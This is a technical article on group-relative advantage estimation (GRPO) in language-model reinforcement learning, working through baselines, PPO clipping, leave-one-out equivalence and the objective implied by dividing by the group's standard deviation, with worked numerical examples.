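# Group-relative advantage estimation in reinforcement learning for language models, and the limits of assigning credit by sampling

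## Policy gradients, baselines and advantages

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in training a large language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate written examples of good answers. In this stage, the model writes responses to a set of prompts, a grader gives each response a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the highly rewarded ones more probable. Developers use reinforcement learning to fit models to human preferences and to make them better at mathematics, code and tool use.

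Credit assignment is difficult because a response can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), while the reward is usually a single number given at the end. The training method has to determine whether that number is good or bad for the prompt, and which parts of the response contributed to it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, introduced a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. It uses this average in place of the value function, a quantity from older reinforcement learning theory, and much of what can go wrong with GRPO comes from the difference between the two.

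### A response as many actions or as one

Reinforcement learning theory describes a policy that observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, map these terms onto text generation. The policy is the language model itself. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is simply the old one with that token appended. An episode is one complete response. The reward is typically zero at every token except the last, so all the feedback sits at the end. (For an agent that runs commands or searches the web, tool output enters the text as well, and the next state no longer depends on the model alone.)

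A reward for a finished response is called an outcome reward. It can come from a reward model trained on pairs of responses that people or other models have compared, or from a second language model acting as a judge. A verifiable reward comes from a program that applies a rule, such as comparing the final answer with the known solution or running the generated code against unit tests. The simplest version is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Process reward models score each reasoning step separately, but they need step labels, which are expensive to get from people and often less accurate when they come from sampling. GRPO was first used with a learned reward model, but later became known largely for its use with verifiable rewards.

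Because the only reward comes at the end, the process can also be described as a one-step problem, known as a bandit, instead of a long sequence of decisions. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that one can treat the entire response as a single action. The prompt is then the context, and the reward follows immediately. The two descriptions share the same objective but differ in whether a method assigns credit once per response or once per token.

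The choice also explains why language-model training rarely uses discounting. Standard reinforcement learning discounts distant rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 per step. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that practically all language-model implementations use $\gamma = 1$, because the reward applies to the whole response and discounting would shrink the credit of early tokens for no good reason. Lambert expects discounting to matter again for agents whose steps are separate decisions.

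### The policy gradient

Fix a prompt $x$. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ produces response $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for it. Training tries to raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y).$$

The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it directly. The chain rule offers a way round: $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and therefore

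$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the policy produces, so sampling can estimate it. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the response's score, the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable. The score multiplied by the reward equals the true gradient on average. This estimate doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the reward can come from a pass-or-fail test.

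Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived this rule for networks of random units and named it REINFORCE.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$ that sets the success rate through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The expected reward is $p$ and its derivative is $p(1-p)$, so at $p = 0.25$ the true gradient is 0.1875. The right response has score $1 - p = 0.75$ and the wrong one has score $-p = -0.25$. One sampled response therefore gives an estimate of $1 \times 0.75 = 0.75$ a quarter of the time and $0 \times (-0.25) = 0$ the rest of the time. These estimates average to the true gradient, but each one is either four times too large or zero.

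For a real response, the log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the score is too:

$$r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = r(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before token $t$. Every token in the response gets the same multiplier, whether it was the decisive insight or a comma. Williams already saw the cost of this in 1992. The version of REINFORCE for episodes with one final reward was especially slow in simulations, which Williams put down to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". The formula does survive the move to agents, because the probabilities of tool outputs do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out of the gradient.

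### Subtracting a baseline

In the example, sampling the wrong response did not change the policy, because its reward was zero. If the rewards were 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, sampling the wrong response would make it *more* probable. The updates would still be correct on average, because the right response would get a slightly larger multiplier, but any single update could move the policy in the wrong direction.

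The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward and use $(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, the gradient stays unbiased, meaning that its average does not move. The proof takes one line, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

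Williams proved the general form of this result, which allows $b$ to vary with the input and with past rewards. The requirement that $b$ not depend on the sampled response matters because, in the extreme case where $b$ is the response's own reward, every gradient estimate is zero and the policy never changes.

With $p$ still at 0.25, the effect of several baselines is as follows.

| Rewards (right / wrong) | Baseline | Estimate if right | Estimate if wrong | Average | Variance |
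|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| 1 / 0 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.574 |
| 11 / 10 | 0 | 8.25 | −2.5 | 0.1875 | 21.7 |
| 11 / 10 | 10.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |

All five average to the true gradient, but their variance differs by a factor of more than 400, and a badly chosen baseline (−1 here) gives higher variance than no baseline. When the baseline lies between the two rewards, both estimates are positive, so every sample moves the policy toward the right response. Williams similarly described how learning with always-positive rewards and no baseline becomes a biased random walk that sometimes settles on the inferior output, while learning with a baseline between the two rewards moves steadily toward the better one.

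The theorem does not determine which baseline to use. The usual choice is the expected reward, which does not quite minimise the variance. Williams noted that the baseline that minimises it is harder to estimate.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\hat g$ an estimate of it. The bias is $\mathbb{E}[\hat g] - g$, the error that remains after averaging over endless repetitions. The variance is $\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2$, the scatter around that average. The mean squared error combines them. For a batch of $N$ independent responses, each of which contributes an estimate with variance $V$, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write it as

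$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \|\text{bias}\|^2 + \frac{V}{N}.$$

More responses shrink the second term and leave the first alone. In the two-response example, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.25 cuts $V$ by a factor of 2.25, so it is worth as much as sampling 2.25 times as many responses. (Estimates that share a baseline computed from one another's rewards are not independent, and the unit to count is then the group.)

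Accepting some bias can be sensible. Suppose another estimator in the example has variance 0.01 per response but a bias of 0.03. Its mean squared error is $0.0009 + 0.01/N$, against $0.047/N$ for the unbiased estimator with baseline 0.25. The biased estimator therefore has the lower error up to about 41 responses, after which the unbiased estimator is more accurate by a margin that grows with $N$.

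### The value function and the advantage

The value function is the expected final reward from a given point. At the level of the prompt it is $V(x) = \mathbb{E}[r(y) \mid x]$, which is the success rate $p$ when rewards are 1 and 0. The advantage of a response is its reward minus this value, $A(x, y) = r(y) - V(x)$, so the same reward gives a different advantage depending on how likely the policy was to succeed. On a prompt that the policy solves a quarter of the time, a correct response has advantage 0.75 and an incorrect one −0.25. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.9, a correct response has advantage 0.1 and an incorrect one −0.9.

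Both definitions carry over to tokens. $V(x, y_{<t})$ is the expected final reward given the prefix, averaged over all the ways the policy might finish it. A token's advantage is the change in value that it causes:

$$A_t = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t}),$$

with the actual reward replacing the first term at the last token. These changes add up to $r(y) - V(x)$, so token-level advantages split the response's advantage into parts.

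Suppose a response to a mathematics problem has three steps, each treated as one action. The value is 0.25 at the prompt. The first step sets up the equation correctly, which raises the value to 0.60. The second contains an arithmetic error, which lowers it to 0.10. The third gives the wrong final answer, and the reward is 0. The three advantages are +0.35, −0.50 and −0.10, which sum to −0.25. A method that assigns a single advantage to the whole response would give −0.25 to all three steps, including the correct first one.

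Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) state in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting each action's score by its true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. Intuitively, an update then raises the probability of an action exactly when the action is better than the policy's default behaviour. The true advantage is unknown, so the classical solution is to train a critic, a second network that predicts the value at every prefix.

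### How PPO limits each update

Sampling responses is expensive, so developers like to take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. The standard correction multiplies each token's advantage by the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at sampling time. Left unchecked, the optimiser can push this ratio very far from 1 on the strength of a handful of samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which maximises the average over tokens of

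$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big),$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, say 0.2. The clip function holds the ratio inside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

If a token had probability 0.10 when it was sampled and its advantage is positive, the gradient raises its probability until it reaches 0.12, then becomes zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient lowers the probability until it reaches 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes this limit one-sided, so if the probability has moved in the wrong direction, for example to 0.07 despite a positive advantage, the gradient still corrects it.

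The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robotics tasks with very small networks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best setting of a rival penalty method averaged 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because training on one task ended far below the random policy. None of these tests involved language models, where the importance of clipping depends on how many times training reuses each batch. On the first gradient step the ratio is 1 everywhere, so clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of samples, so clipping should have had little effect in its training run.

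Clipping limits how far a token's probability moves in one round, but it does not make $\hat A_t$ more accurate. If a token's estimated advantage is wrongly positive, the update still pushes its probability up.

### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO normally gets its advantages from a critic through generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues set out in the 2015 paper. Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ the reward after it, which is zero except at the end. Define the one-step change

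$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

with $V = 0$ once the response is over. The estimator is a weighted sum of this change and all later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate relies on the critic's later predictions. At $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_t$ remains. This is pure bootstrapping, which uses the critic's next prediction in place of the reward the response went on to obtain. The variance is low, but any error in the critic biases the gradient. At $\lambda = 1$ (with $\gamma = 1$) the intermediate predictions cancel and the estimate becomes $r(y) - V_t$, the actual reward minus a baseline. It is unbiased however poor the critic is, by the same argument as before, since $V_t$ depends only on the prefix. Its variance is high because it includes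 all the randomness in the rest of the response.

Here is the three-step response again, with a perfect critic and $\gamma = 1$.

| $\lambda$ | Correct set-up | Arithmetic slip | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.250 | −0.600 | −0.100 |
| 0.95 | −0.215 | −0.595 | −0.100 |
| 0.5 | +0.075 | −0.550 | −0.100 |
| 0 | +0.350 | −0.500 | −0.100 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the correct set-up receives a negative advantage because of a slip that came after it. Its advantage averages +0.35 over many responses with the same set-up, but any single sample can have the wrong sign. At $\lambda = 0$ the sign is right from the first sample, but only because the critic was perfect. A critic that put the value after the set-up at 0.15 instead of 0.60 would give that step −0.10 every time, and no amount of sampling would fix it. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more harmful than variance because it can lead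 training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters more for long responses, because the final reward has weight $\lambda^k$ in the advantage estimate for a token $k$ steps earlier. At $\lambda = 0.95$ and a distance of 1,000 tokens, that weight is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, so credit for the start of a long response depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

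### Why developers wanted to drop the critic

*DeepSeekMath*'s first argument against the critic is that it requires a lot of memory and computation, since in PPO it is typically another model of about the same size as the policy. By Lambert's count, PPO with a learned reward model needs four models: the policy, the reward model, a frozen reference copy that discourages drift, and the critic. Only the policy and the critic have to be trained throughout the run.

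A critic may also be inaccurate, because it must predict the expected reward at every token but its training signal is usually one number after the last token. *DeepSeekMath* says this "may complicate" training a value function that is accurate at every token. Lambert adds that research has not established best practices for building a value function out of a language model. If the predictions are poor, the developer has trained a second model that either biases the advantage estimates (at low $\lambda$) or provides little more than a noisy baseline (at high $\lambda$).

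GRPO removes the critic and uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline. Using 64 responses per question, *DeepSeekMath* raised its model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Because this compares the model before and after reinforcement learning, it is evidence that GRPO works but little evidence of how well a good critic would have done. The open-source community still largely adopted this approach. Wei and colleagues report that developers said they wanted to save memory, keep training simple and avoid unreliable value estimates, and that interest in critics has recently revived after several strong results.

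The drawback of this saving is that a group's average reward estimates only $V(x)$, the value at the prompt, and not the value at any later prefix. Every token in a response therefore receives the same advantage. Even the estimate of $V(x)$ can be inaccurate, because it is based on only a handful of samples.

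## How a group of responses is turned into advantages

### One training step

A GRPO step begins with a batch of $P$ prompts. Each prompt goes through the following stages, shown here for a group of $G = 8$ responses.

1. The current policy writes eight responses independently. A frozen record of their token probabilities serves as $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. The grader scores them. Suppose two are correct and six are not, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s.
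3. The training program subtracts the group's average, $\hat p = 0.25$, from every reward. This gives centred advantages of +0.75 for a correct response and −0.25 for an incorrect one.
4. It divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. The standardised advantages are +1.73 and −0.58.
5. It gives every token of a response that response's advantage.
6. It updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

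With $\bar r$ for the group's average reward and $|y_i|$ for the number of tokens in response $i$, the advantage and the quantity to maximise are

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}, \qquad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big).$$

The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. Lambert notes that many recipes with verifiable rewards omit this penalty.

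Implementations differ slightly in how they compute the standard deviation, which changes the estimate, as Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) point out in *OR ELSE*. If the variance formula divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, the advantages in the example become +1.62 and −0.54. Group sizes vary much more. Rane and colleagues used 2 responses per prompt, while the original GRPO run used 64.

Clipping applies to the probability ratio and does not change the advantage, as Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. A token in a correct response therefore starts with its full weight of 1.73. Its probability can still move past the clipping limit, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. Clipping may be rare in practice. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained models on human preferences with PPO and found that clipping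 affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and that switching it off made no meaningful difference to learning.

The factor $1/|y_i|$ gives each response the same total weight whatever its length, so a token in a long response counts for less. In the example, each token of an incorrect 200-token response has weight −0.0029, and each token of an incorrect 2,000-token response has a tenth of that. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this favours shorter correct answers and longer incorrect ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without the divisions by length and by standard deviation, and the version without them wrote much shorter incorrect answers on test problems. They removed both divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, but dividing by the standard deviation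 has no comparably direct link to length. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, so the problem isn't specific to GRPO.

### The closed form for right and wrong answers

When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on how many responses are correct. Let $n_+$ be the number of correct responses and $n_-$ the number of incorrect ones. The average is $n_+/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n_+ n_-}/G$, so a correct response receives

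$$\hat A_+ = \frac{1 - n_+/G}{\sqrt{n_+ n_-}/G} = \sqrt{\frac{n_-}{n_+}}, \qquad \text{and an incorrect one} \qquad \hat A_- = -\sqrt{\frac{n_+}{n_-}}.$$

For a group of eight this gives:

| Correct of 8 | Centred (right / wrong) | Standardised (right / wrong) | Total standardised weight on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +0.750 / −0.250 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 3.46 |
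| 3 | +0.625 / −0.375 | +1.29 / −0.77 | 3.87 |
| 4 | +0.500 / −0.500 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | +0.375 / −0.625 | +0.77 / −1.29 | 3.87 |
| 6 | +0.250 / −0.750 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 2.65 |

With zero or eight correct, every centred advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. (Code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

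A rare success gets a large advantage, and the effect grows with group size. Wang and colleagues give the example of $G = 16$, where a lone correct response receives $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. For a given group size, a correct response's advantage depends only on how many responses are correct, so a lucky guess receives as much as a sound derivation. The specific reward values do not matter as long as correct answers score higher, so rewards of +1 and −1 would produce the same advantages as 11 and 10. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

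### Leaving out a response's own reward

A baseline should not depend on the sampled response, but the group average does, because the response's own reward is one of the eight rewards being averaged.

The leave-one-out baseline avoids the problem by averaging only the other $G - 1$ rewards:

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j .$$

In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), Kool, van Hoof and Welling trained a network to propose routes for the travelling salesman problem. They sampled several routes for each map and compared each route with a baseline computed from the others. In a later paper, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), they trace the idea to Mnih and Rezende (2016). Ahmadian and colleagues applied the method to language models as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), treating the whole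 response as a single action. Their simpler alternative was a running average of all rewards so far in training, which needs no extra samples but gives easy and hard prompts the same baseline.

In the example, one of the seven other responses to a correct response is correct, so its advantage is $1 - 1/7 = +0.857$. For an incorrect response, two of the other seven are correct, and its advantage is $0 - 2/7 = -0.286$. Both are 8/7 times the centred values of +0.75 and −0.25. This holds for any rewards, because the other responses' rewards sum to $G\bar r - r_i$:

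$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

RLOO and mean-centring are therefore the same estimator up to a constant, as both Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues observe.

The expected gradient shows why including a response's own reward does so little harm. Let $s_i$ be the score of response $i$ and $g$ the true gradient for the prompt. The average reward contains $r_j/G$ for every response in the group. For another response $j$, the product $r_j s_i$ averages to zero, because the two responses are independent and a score averages to zero. For the response itself, $r_i s_i$ averages to $g$. Subtracting the group average thus removes exactly $g/G$:

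$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i - \bar r)\,s_i\big] = g - \frac{g}{G} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{G}\Big)\,g .$$

With eight responses, the expected update points in the same direction as the true gradient but is seven-eighths as large. In the earlier one-parameter example, where the true gradient at $p = 0.25$ was 0.1875, mean-centring would average 0.164. Multiplying the learning rate by 8/7 corrects for this. For a group of $G$ responses the factor is $(G-1)/G$, which is zero at $G = 1$ because the baseline is the response's own reward. The factor would distort training only if group sizes differed within a batch, because the gradient would be scaled by 1/2 for a prompt with two responses and by 15/16 for a prompt with sixteen.

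This argument covers only centring. The standard deviation also depends on the sampled rewards, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) point out in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that dividing by it does bias the gradient. Lambert attributes the practical difference between GRPO and RLOO mainly to two other choices: whether the code uses PPO-style clipping, and whether the penalty for drifting from the reference model is a separate loss term or part of the reward. If it is part of the reward, a response can fall below the group's average because of drift, even when its answer is as good as the others.

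### The update as a set of pairwise comparisons

On the first gradient step all probability ratios are 1. Without the divisions by length and standard deviation, the leave-one-out update for one prompt is $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i^{\text{LOO}} s_i$. Each advantage in it is an average of differences $r_i - r_j$ between that response and the others. Any two responses $i$ and $j$ therefore meet twice in the sum, once as $s_i(r_i - r_j)$ and once as $s_j(r_j - r_i)$. Adding these gives $(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j)$. Zhou and colleagues use this to write the whole update as an average over pairs:

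$$\hat g = \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j).$$

Eight responses form 28 pairs. In the example, one pair contains two correct responses and 15 pairs contain two incorrect ones. These 16 pairs contribute nothing because the two responses in each have equal rewards. Each of the remaining 12 pairs contains a correct response and an incorrect one, and moves the policy toward the correct response and away from the incorrect one. Each correct response appears in six of these 12 pairs and each incorrect response in two, so a correct response's advantage is three times as large in magnitude.

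With 0/1 rewards the sum simplifies further. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, apart from the constant $G/(G-1)$, the leave-one-out update is

$$\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average scores of the correct and incorrect responses. Dividing by the standard deviation replaces $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ with its square root. For a single prompt, the two methods therefore move the parameters in the same direction and differ only in how far. Across a batch they can differ in direction too, because they weight the prompts differently.

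The pairwise form also shows that the advantages in a group must sum to zero, because each comparison takes from one response what it adds to another. If all eight responses open with the same sentence, the group provides no evidence on whether it was a good way to start, and the updates to that sentence's probability cancel exactly unless the code divides each response's contribution by its length.

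Advantages depend only on the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every reward in a group leaves them unchanged. This is convenient with a reward model trained on comparisons, where a score of zero has no fixed meaning. It also means that a group of good responses gets the same advantages as a group of poor ones if the gaps between their rewards match.

The baseline for one prompt uses no information from other prompts. If the policy has just failed eight times on each of a hundred similar problems, the next group's average still comes only from its own eight rewards. Updates from one prompt affect the others, because all prompts share the model's parameters, but each estimate of a prompt's difficulty is made from scratch. A critic, by contrast, can use what it has learned from earlier prompts. The pairwise form is the starting point for a theory of how the gradient's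 error shrinks as the group grows.

### Whether the symmetry limits exploration

The advantages in a group sum to zero, so correct and incorrect responses always carry equal total weight. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* that this stops GRPO from finding correct answers that the policy rarely produces.

Their argument treats every possible response $b$ as a separate option with its own logit, the number that a softmax turns into a probability. If $C$ is the sum of the advantages in the group, one update changes the logit in proportion to

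$$\hat A_b\,\mathbb{1}[b \text{ was sampled}] - C\,\pi(b).$$

In GRPO, $C = 0$, so the logit of an unsampled response does not change. If the training program divides the positive advantages by 10, the example has $C = 2 \times 0.173 - 6 \times 0.577 = -3.12$. The logit of every unsampled response then rises slightly, in proportion to that response's current probability. If the program multiplies the positive advantages by 10 instead, $C$ is +31.2 and those logits fall.

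The algebra is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Yu and colleagues draw. The probabilities of real responses depend on shared parameters, so reinforcing one correct solution also raises the probability of similar unsampled ones. A negative $C$ boosts unsampled wrong answers as readily as right ones. True advantages also average to zero under the policy by definition, so the zero sum is not specific to groups. Breaking the symmetry therefore means optimising something other than the expected reward.

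That may still be worth doing, and Yu and colleagues tested it directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two small open models, on the MATH dataset with $G = 8$, and scaled the advantages of correct responses up or down tenfold. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For the Qwen model, scaling down beat ordinary GRPO on all three benchmarks, and the gap widened as $k$ grew. Scaling up did not help, and at $k$ above 16 it did clearly worse on two of the three. The policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, fell fastest when correct responses had extra weight and rose when they had less. But the higher entropy also led to a sudden increase, late in training, in the number of problems with no correct response.

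The proposed remedy, A-GRAE, shrinks the positive advantages while the batch's average reward is low and restores them as that average rises. It also shifts weight from easy prompts to hard ones during training. The table gives pass@k in percent for the Qwen model. W-REINFORCE, an earlier method, also reduces the weight of correct responses.

| Method | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
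|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.4 | 96.3 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 40.6 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 95.0 | 10.3 | 46.7 | 60.2 | 92.5 |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO with A-GRAE | 78.3 | 96.5 | 11.3 | 56.7 | 62.6 | 97.5 |

GRPO made the model much better on single attempts but did not increase the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts, and reduced that share on two benchmarks. Both methods that give correct responses less weight recovered most or all of that loss. However, the differences at $k = 256$ amount to only a few problems. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain from 46.7% to 56.7% is three problems.

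These results are decent evidence that giving correct responses less weight preserves variety. They are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, since a policy that reinforces its successes less strongly will also concentrate on them more slowly, whatever happens to the logits of unsampled responses. Reweighting prompts can also improve pass@k. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the exact gradient of pass@k for a prompt is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. The multiplier is the same for right and wrong answers, and for large $k$ it shifts weight to prompts that the policy seldom solves. (An unbiased estimate of this gradient from a finite group does weight right and wrong answers differently.) A developer who wants the policy to be able to solve more problems could therefore change how much each prompt counts and leave the balance between right and wrong answers roughly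 as it is.

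## What dividing by the group's standard deviation changes

Because dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, it also changes the quantity that training maximises.

### The objective behind the division

With 0/1 rewards, the true standard deviation of a reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and a large group estimates it accurately. Without the division, a prompt's average update is $\nabla_\theta p$, the gradient of its success rate. With the division it becomes

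$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big),$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $2 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}} \cdot \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, conclude that GRPO with large groups maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts, where the plain policy gradient maximises the average of $p$.

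Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to the arcsine objective, while raising another prompt's rate from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. Both changes increase the average success rate by the same amount.

The table gives the weight that a small gain in success rate receives, first for very large groups and then for $G = 8$. The last two columns show the average update for large groups under the earlier one-parameter policy, where $\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)$.

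| Success rate $p$ | Weight, large group | Weight, $G = 8$ | Update without division | Update with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.59 | 2.47 | 0.048 | 0.218 |
| 0.25 | 2.31 | 2.03 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 4.59 | 2.47 | 0.048 | 0.218 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives hard prompts more influence on training but does not make them dominate it. In the one-parameter example, a prompt with a 5% success rate moves the parameter 19% as far as one with a 50% success rate, and the division raises this to 44%. A prompt that the policy solves 95% of the time gets the same boost as one that it solves 5% of the time.

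Other ways of weighting responses correspond to other objectives. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives roughly the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and that fine-tuning only on the correct responses gives roughly $\log p$. The small constant that code adds to the standard deviation also changes the objective, bringing it closer to $p$ as the constant grows.

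### The exact update for a finite group

The extra weight on extreme prompts is much smaller at $G = 8$ than in the limit of large $G$. A prompt with a 5% success rate gets eight wrong answers about two thirds of the time, and such a group contributes nothing.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, restate Thrampoulidis and colleagues' formula in terms of the group's own standard deviation, $\sigma = \sqrt{n_+ n_-}/G$. Without the division by length, the GRPO update for one prompt on the first gradient step is

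$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Dr. GRPO, a variant discussed below, has $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$, while DAPO keeps $\sigma$ and replaces groups where $\sigma$ is zero. Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the length of the update, which is strictly true only for a policy with one parameter. In a language model, the difference $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ also has a length, which varies from group to group.

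Bay and Yearick calculated the effect of this weighting on 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset, using success rates measured from 64 attempts at each problem by Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the total gradient that goes to prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

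The same simulation ran 150 training steps on 6,000 artificial prompts. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. This probably overstates the benefit, because each prompt had its own parameter and progress on one could not interfere with another. Dividing by $\sigma$, which is never above 0.5, also at least doubles every advantage, so part of the gap may come from larger steps.

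### Difficulty bias, stable variance or adaptive step size

Liu and colleagues consider the weighting a mistake. They call it a question-level difficulty bias, because questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves count for more than those in between. Their method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation.

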